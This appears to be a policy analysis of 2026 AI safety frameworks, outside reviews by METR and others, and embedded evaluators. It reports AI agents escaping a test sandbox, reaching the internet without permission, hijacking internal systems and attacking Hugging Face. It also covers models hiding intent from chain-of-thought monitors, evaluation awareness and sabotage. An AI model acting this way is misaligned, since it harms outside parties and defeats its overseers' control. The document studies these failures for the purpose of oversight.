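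Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of the four categories, but published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

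OpenAI promised less than the allegation suggests. The document says OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also says the company publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch, but that statement doesn't mention tiers. The document defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could not have assigned one. OpenAI also promises only "appropriate" mitigations and lists none by tier, although Fortune reported that each tier comes with its own.

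Other passages are harder for OpenAI to explain. The document says, without qualification, that the company reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also says OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI made that estimate for Astra, readers could expect some details of it at launch.

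The omission hid more in some categories than in others, because some of the tiers are nearly the same as the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI did publish results for those thresholds.

| Category | Tiers defined in the newer framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework | What readers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High matches Tier 2, Critical matches Tier 3 | Very little, since OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical |
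| CBRN weapons | Three | High and Critical for biology and chemistry match Tiers 2 and 3 | Little for biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | No tier existed to publish |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as "exploratory" | Only partial matches, such as self-improvement | OpenAI's overall judgement of whether people could still detect and control what the model did |

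For cyber offence, the missing tier was almost purely a documentation failure. Anyone who read that Astra was Critical could infer that it belonged in Tier 3, because the two definitions are worded almost identically.

To assign a tier for loss of control, by contrast, OpenAI would have had to judge whether its own monitoring could be trusted. A model reaches Tier 2 if it performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. The reliability of OpenAI's monitoring was a pressing question because in July the company had disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

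A published tier would not have prevented anything by itself, and a company could assign Tier 1 without much thought. The reasons behind the tier would have been the valuable part, because outsiders could have challenged them. The procedural check was useful here because it identified the one important risk for which the company had published no overall assessment. It was less useful for judging how serious the omission was, because it counted the harmless gap in cyber offence the same way.

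### What California did

After the February complaint, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Public action began after that summer's Hugging Face incident. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, a formal investigation opened in September. A subpoena followed at the end of that month. The state was also monitoring more broadly whether the AI industry obeyed California's laws, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

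On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

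To decide the claims, the court would have to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which is a merits question. The timing also suggests that the state responded faster to an incident than to the February complaint about documents, although the office may have been looking into that complaint in private.

### Why Anthropic loosened its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, originally used "if-then" commitments, which required the company to have certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is not neutral, having pushed for the change for about a year, but he also describes problems that a company would normally prefer not to disclose.

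The old policy's clearest success was protecting Anthropic's models against jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers prioritized filters that screen conversations for such requests, largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Putting the filters into use took cooperation from across the company. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners that offered the models on other platforms had to use the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very much like the policy, but he is less sure that it was worth the effort.

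Karnofsky's account of computer security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the required level of security meant. Some thought it had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others assumed a much lower standard.

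The worst problems came from the next level of safeguards, which staff generally understood to require protection against attacks by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without slowing development drastically, possibly for years, and he did not think it would help for Anthropic to slow down alone. The goal was so unrealistic that people stopped using it to guide their work.

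It also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they had found that a model had the relevant capabilities, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders cannot confirm this. A severe penalty can therefore weaken the review that is supposed to trigger it, because the reviewers work for the company that would be penalized.

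The pressure is greatest when the evidence is unclear, and Karnofsky expects it to stay that way for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in this position can defend either answer, and under the old policy one was far more burdensome than the other.

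Version 3 divides the old policy into three parts. The first is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The second is a series of risk reports, in which Anthropic describes the current level of risk without having to argue that it has met a standard. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain its reasons and compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. The third is a roadmap of safety goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it missed them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and annoyed managers to be enough to keep staff working towards them.

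### Whether looser commitments can be checked

Critics reply that a safety commitment means little if the company can rewrite it. Gallagher describes the old policy as the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made, and cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher also objects to Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them. The framework was therefore hard to violate, although it was legally binding, and Anthropic could break its more detailed policy without legal consequences.

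Karnofsky agrees with the critics on some points. He doesn't believe that any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, and he accepts that regulators can't leave safety to the companies. If he is right about pausing, dropping the commitment reduced safety very little. But it did deprive outsiders of a clear test, because they could ask under the old policy whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were there. Now they can easily check that a risk report exists, but they need expertise to judge whether it is any good. Karnofsky concedes that the new policy's text doesn't force companies to write good reports, and hopes that comparisons between companies will.

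Precise wording makes a breach easier to see, but it can still leave room to argue about which models a rule covers. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, whose framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, which could reflect real improvement or an effort to get just under the limit.

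Google's framework makes a vaguer promise, calling for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that it had carried out additional ones. Few people would deny that the increase was material, but the framework has no numerical threshold that outsiders could use to judge whether Google had complied.

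Karnofsky's evidence supports specific promises more than his conclusion might suggest. The jailbreak goal worked because staff knew what they had to build and could build it. The security goal caused confusion because people interpreted it differently. This evidence counts against unachievable commitments but not against exact ones. If the roadmap gives dates and measurable results, outsiders could count how many goals Anthropic met, missed or weakened. If most of the goals are too vague to count this way, the critics will have been right.

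Ratings of published frameworks can't show whether companies followed them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, which is useful evidence that the documents leave out a great deal, but they don't measure conduct. A framework can earn credit for requiring misalignment safeguards whether or not the company puts them in place. A company that writes detailed commitments and breaks some of them could therefore outscore one that promises little and does more. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

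### Compliance reviews by third parties

An outside reviewer could check a company's conduct using information the public can't see. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework. It covers six practical questions: who does the review, what information they see, how they judge compliance, what they publish, how the findings affect the company's decisions and when the review happens. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

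OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex after that paper, but the dispute helps show what a deeper review could add. In a minimal review, reviewers might only check whether OpenAI had written a Safeguards Report on misalignment, and would find that the company considered it unnecessary. In a more ambitious review, they might interview staff and read the internal evidence for the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. In a comprehensive review, they might test that claim independently before release and have their findings count in the decision to go ahead. They would then be judging whether the evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion, which goes well beyond checking procedure.

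Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and to give staff and outsiders more confidence that a company keeps its commitments. Even a minimal review would probably have caught the missing loss-of-control assessment in time to fix it, and it could have forced OpenAI to settle what the cyber clause meant before anyone had a release to defend. They also discuss drawbacks, including cost, damage to a company's reputation and the risk of leaking sensitive information. Illinois will require a form of compliance review when its audits begin in 2028.

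A more basic danger is that an audit can give false assurance. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company had designed it to be easy to pass. The public might then take a clean audit to mean that the models are safe. The same problem arose when five laboratories validated DNA software, because all of them could count as compliant with a standard that demanded little. An auditor could reduce the risk by stating what the framework failed to require and listing every clause that the company had to interpret in its own favour. That would also make it harder for a company to benefit from vague drafting.

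Gallagher would prefer that someone other than the companies write the standards. In US financial reporting, a private board of experts writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and auditors check whether companies follow them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. The policy writer Dean Ball instead sees SB 53's lack of detailed rules as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. His argument is strongest for technical details, such as which autonomy test to use, and weaker for a rule that a company must publish its assessment of each risk it has named. Such a rule would have covered the most important omission in the September complaint and would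 not go out of date with the next model.

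## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk claims

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. A compliance review would check whether Anthropic had written the report its policy promised. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, did a merits review, which examined whether the evidence supported the conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the evidence did not, but agreed that the risk was very low.

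### The survey of 16 employees

A model that could do a researcher's job without help might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep up, or it might advance dangerous research in other fields. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even its entry-level researchers. It also expected the automation of AI research to give early warning of automation in other fields, so it considered the risk very low in every field. The model scored so highly on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

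The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates as different as 45% and 0.1%. All 16 respondents could therefore have chosen it while believing that the risk was far from very low.

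Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even so, rechecking only the alarming answers tends to reduce their number, even if everyone is honest.

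The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that it would help to rule ASL-4, a higher risk level in Anthropic's policy, in or out. A heading described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see". Karnofsky has written about the pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lack dangerous capabilities, and staff who knew what the survey was for may have felt that pressure.

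METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The trial suggests that a survey is a poor way to measure a model's danger, but it gives no reason to think that the survey hid one, because staff who made the same error would overrate the model.

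The argument had two gaps that better survey answers would not have filled. Anthropic gave no explicit case for treating AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology. It also considered only full automation, although progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. People had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

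Checking that the report existed would not have revealed any of this, because Anthropic had published a report on the right subject, with evidence and a conclusion. Outcome review would not have revealed it either, because the conclusion appears to have been true and no catastrophe followed. The fault lay in the step from the evidence to the conclusion. This fault matters because Anthropic could use the same survey on a later model, and a question whose most sceptical answer is "below 50%" could give the same reassurance about a model much closer to the threshold.

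One weakness in METR's reasons for agreeing is that they rely on months of uneventful public use, which is evidence nobody has before a release. METR received the supporting material on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April, far too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the risk report nor the review covered. The review had some effect on the risk report. METR wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and restore the word "modest", which the report had omitted when describing the survey question.

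### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions, such as poisoning its successor's training data, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

The most useful finding in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers read for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for expressing bad intent in this reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while behaving no better. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic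 looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication within Anthropic. A procedural reviewer would have accepted the completed checklist, including the wrong answer. The checklist still helped because it made Anthropic commit to a specific claim that METR could question.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. After the review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

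That is a serious limit, but Anthropic did respond to criticism. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might act on simple bad motives without ever writing them down. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model was not very capable.

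By early 2026 that reason had become weaker. METR's main worry in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and it suspected that there were other similar cases. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

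METR based its verdict in both of the 2026 reviews partly on a form of outcome review. This is sensible for a model already in use, but it gives much less protection against a model that causes trouble inside the company before release, or one that behaves well until an unusual opportunity arises.

### How much assurance a review gives

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels meant to show how thorough an outside review was. Without that information, readers can't tell whether reviewers checked the company's records or only read its summary. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. METR's reviews of 2025 and early 2026 seem to belong near the bottom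 of this scale, given what METR conceded about gaming. A high level would not mean that a model was safe, since a thorough audit can still find serious risks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes between outside reviewers who confirm a company's own assessment and those who test the same claim by other methods. Confirmation takes fewer resources and can catch a miscount or an overstated conclusion. But reviewers who start from the company's argument may miss the same problems the company missed. For example, if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, reviewers who repeat the test will get the same reassuring result.

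In its reviews of risk reports, METR mostly criticised arguments that Anthropic supplied. It did more of its own testing for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and see non-public evidence. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR kept editorial control. METR also stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether the published evidence leaves out something important.

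### The assessment with most of the evidence removed

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, in which it set out to estimate for itself how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

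The estimate depends a good deal on how one measures progress. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index might have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

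METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers can't assess that evidence themselves. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because good evidence of how AI speeds up AI research would also show other developers how to do it. But the same reason would apply to almost any strong evidence on the question, so the public may never see much of it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

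The terms let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, state that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without those permissions, readers might have assumed that the report set out all its evidence.

METR's access also revealed that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration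 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, and a reviewer who checked the published sentence against the figure would have passed it. METR, which had the private text, judged that the sentence gave a misleading impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

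### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for three reasons that outsiders who test only the finished model test too late. First, a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and other controls, which a test of the model can't reveal. Third, models may recognise that they are being tested.

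In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some would help attackers or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the information and share reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

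OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Employee-like access; Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
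| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, studying how well OpenAI's alignment tests work | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any extra access; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring to follow | METR sets its own priorities within the run and the access agreed with OpenAI |
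| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI therefore has the final say over most of the scope, and it can also ask evaluators to delay publication. At Anthropic, control has shifted towards the evaluator. In spring 2026 the company could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, but it did not, and it made no redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can no longer block publication under the October arrangement. The heavy redactions in November show that a company can still keep considerable control without a veto.

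Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its team will study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on models the public can already use. This may be the most important restriction at OpenAI, because if the worst problem appears in an unreleased model, the public won't hear of it from Transluce. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, and it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

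Conversations with staff also come with conditions. According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and half-remembered facts, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that corrected the record at Anthropic in 2025, when a follow-up question exposed a mistake in a written answer.

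Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you’re missing". This is a strong objection to any review meant to find omissions because an evaluator who sees only selected documents, like a reviewer of the FBI's Woods Files, can't tell what is missing from them.

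OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

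### Whether the evaluators can act as a check

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison and argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to do that job. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its November assessment.

Gyges questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no money from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation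 to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects, but can't prove, that the money was meant for METR from the start.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, in its defence, says it relies on donations and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator can hardly test a model without using it, so the work requires some of the tokens. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

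Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but AI companies still choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors before the reform. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to soften its criticism. The problem extends beyond METR. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

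METR's published reviews are the best evidence on whether such ties have softened its judgement. METR has agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk every time, but that is weak evidence on its own, as it is when judges approve nearly every warrant, because the risk may really have been low. The reviews also contain specific objections that only a careful reader could have made, and METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold in the month when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The reviews can't show what METR would do if it thought a model was too dangerous to release. Giving METR's reviewers a risk report with planted errors would at least show how many flaws they catch.

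Gyges's argument about staff is stronger. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks to study one question at one company. METR may be able to grow, since it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. METR staff have previously argued that companies' willingness to share information limits outside review more than METR's capacity does. The redactions in November and the restrictions at OpenAI give that argument some support, but more access would also create more work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

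Authority is the hardest gap to close by hiring. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to invite them again. Anthropic's governance has not filled the gap either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, may request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report.

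METR can publish its findings, which can embarrass a company and inform legislators, but it has no official oversight of AI companies. It has never claimed to be a regulator, and its staff have worried that people would assume it had that authority. When METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, it could tell the public, but it could not require Anthropic to add a safeguard or delay a model.

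## What the July 2026 OpenAI incident showed about earlier checks

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they copied four private code repositories and some other internal data.

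Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a software flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had shared information on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

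### Warnings and decisions from May to July

OpenAI's report makes it possible to trace the failure back through two months of warnings.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in a shared software store, asking others for a missing file | No response reported |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
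| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the software store | Responders to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use crashed the store | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the store down and began closing the known routes |
| 7–8 July | They reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the cyber tests on 7 July |
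| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–20 July | They attacked OpenAI's own systems | After a new alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI's staff had seen important parts of the problem before the attack, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the store as a message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the crash did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

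The repairs after the crash were also incomplete. Responders closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker, but they did not fix the agents' tendency to search for weaknesses. The agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of the restart.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had attacked a less watchful target and left OpenAI's systems alone, the failure might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

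Knowing the result can make the earlier decisions seem worse than they were. On 27 June responders saw hacking during a hacking test, and they may have handled many similar alerts that turned out not to matter. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, titled a personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised someone who studies such risks, on-call staff can't fairly be expected to have foreseen it.

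The other two decisions are harder to excuse. The forbidden internet access in late May proved that a boundary had failed, whatever happened next. By 5 July responders knew that agents had taken over an internal system, yet OpenAI restarted the tests two days later without understanding what the agents' behaviour meant for containment. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could".

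The incident shows that OpenAI's checks had a gap, because the run continued after an alert reached the right kind of responder. It doesn't show how often those checks work, since we would also need to know how many other escapes they had stopped and how many nobody had noticed. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own cyber tests. Anthropic found three in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems unnoticed. Those three cases don't establish how often such escapes happen.

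### Which checks were running

OpenAI had safeguards that would probably have prevented the attack or revealed it sooner, but most of them did not cover these tests.

| Check | During the tests | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | On | Agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in supporting software |
| Filters that block dangerous cyber requests | Deliberately off | They would have flagged the test's own high-risk work |
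| Instructions and software used in OpenAI's products | Not used | They can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not used | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not extended to these tests | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
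| Security monitoring | On | It raised alerts in June and July |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters, since leaving them on would have made the model look less capable than it was. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning, and OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. A simple procedural check could have helped by requiring staff to confirm that monitoring was on before they turned the filters off.

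The figures in the last column probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness. OpenAI calculated them after the incident, once it had used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. The results are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of misbehaviour or how many false alarms they would raise.

An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the run. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says it is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. These probes resemble planted-error tests and could be used to estimate a detection rate, which can't be done from the incident alone.

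Some of OpenAI's rules were poorly suited to internal research, including the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. OpenAI argued then that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project said the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

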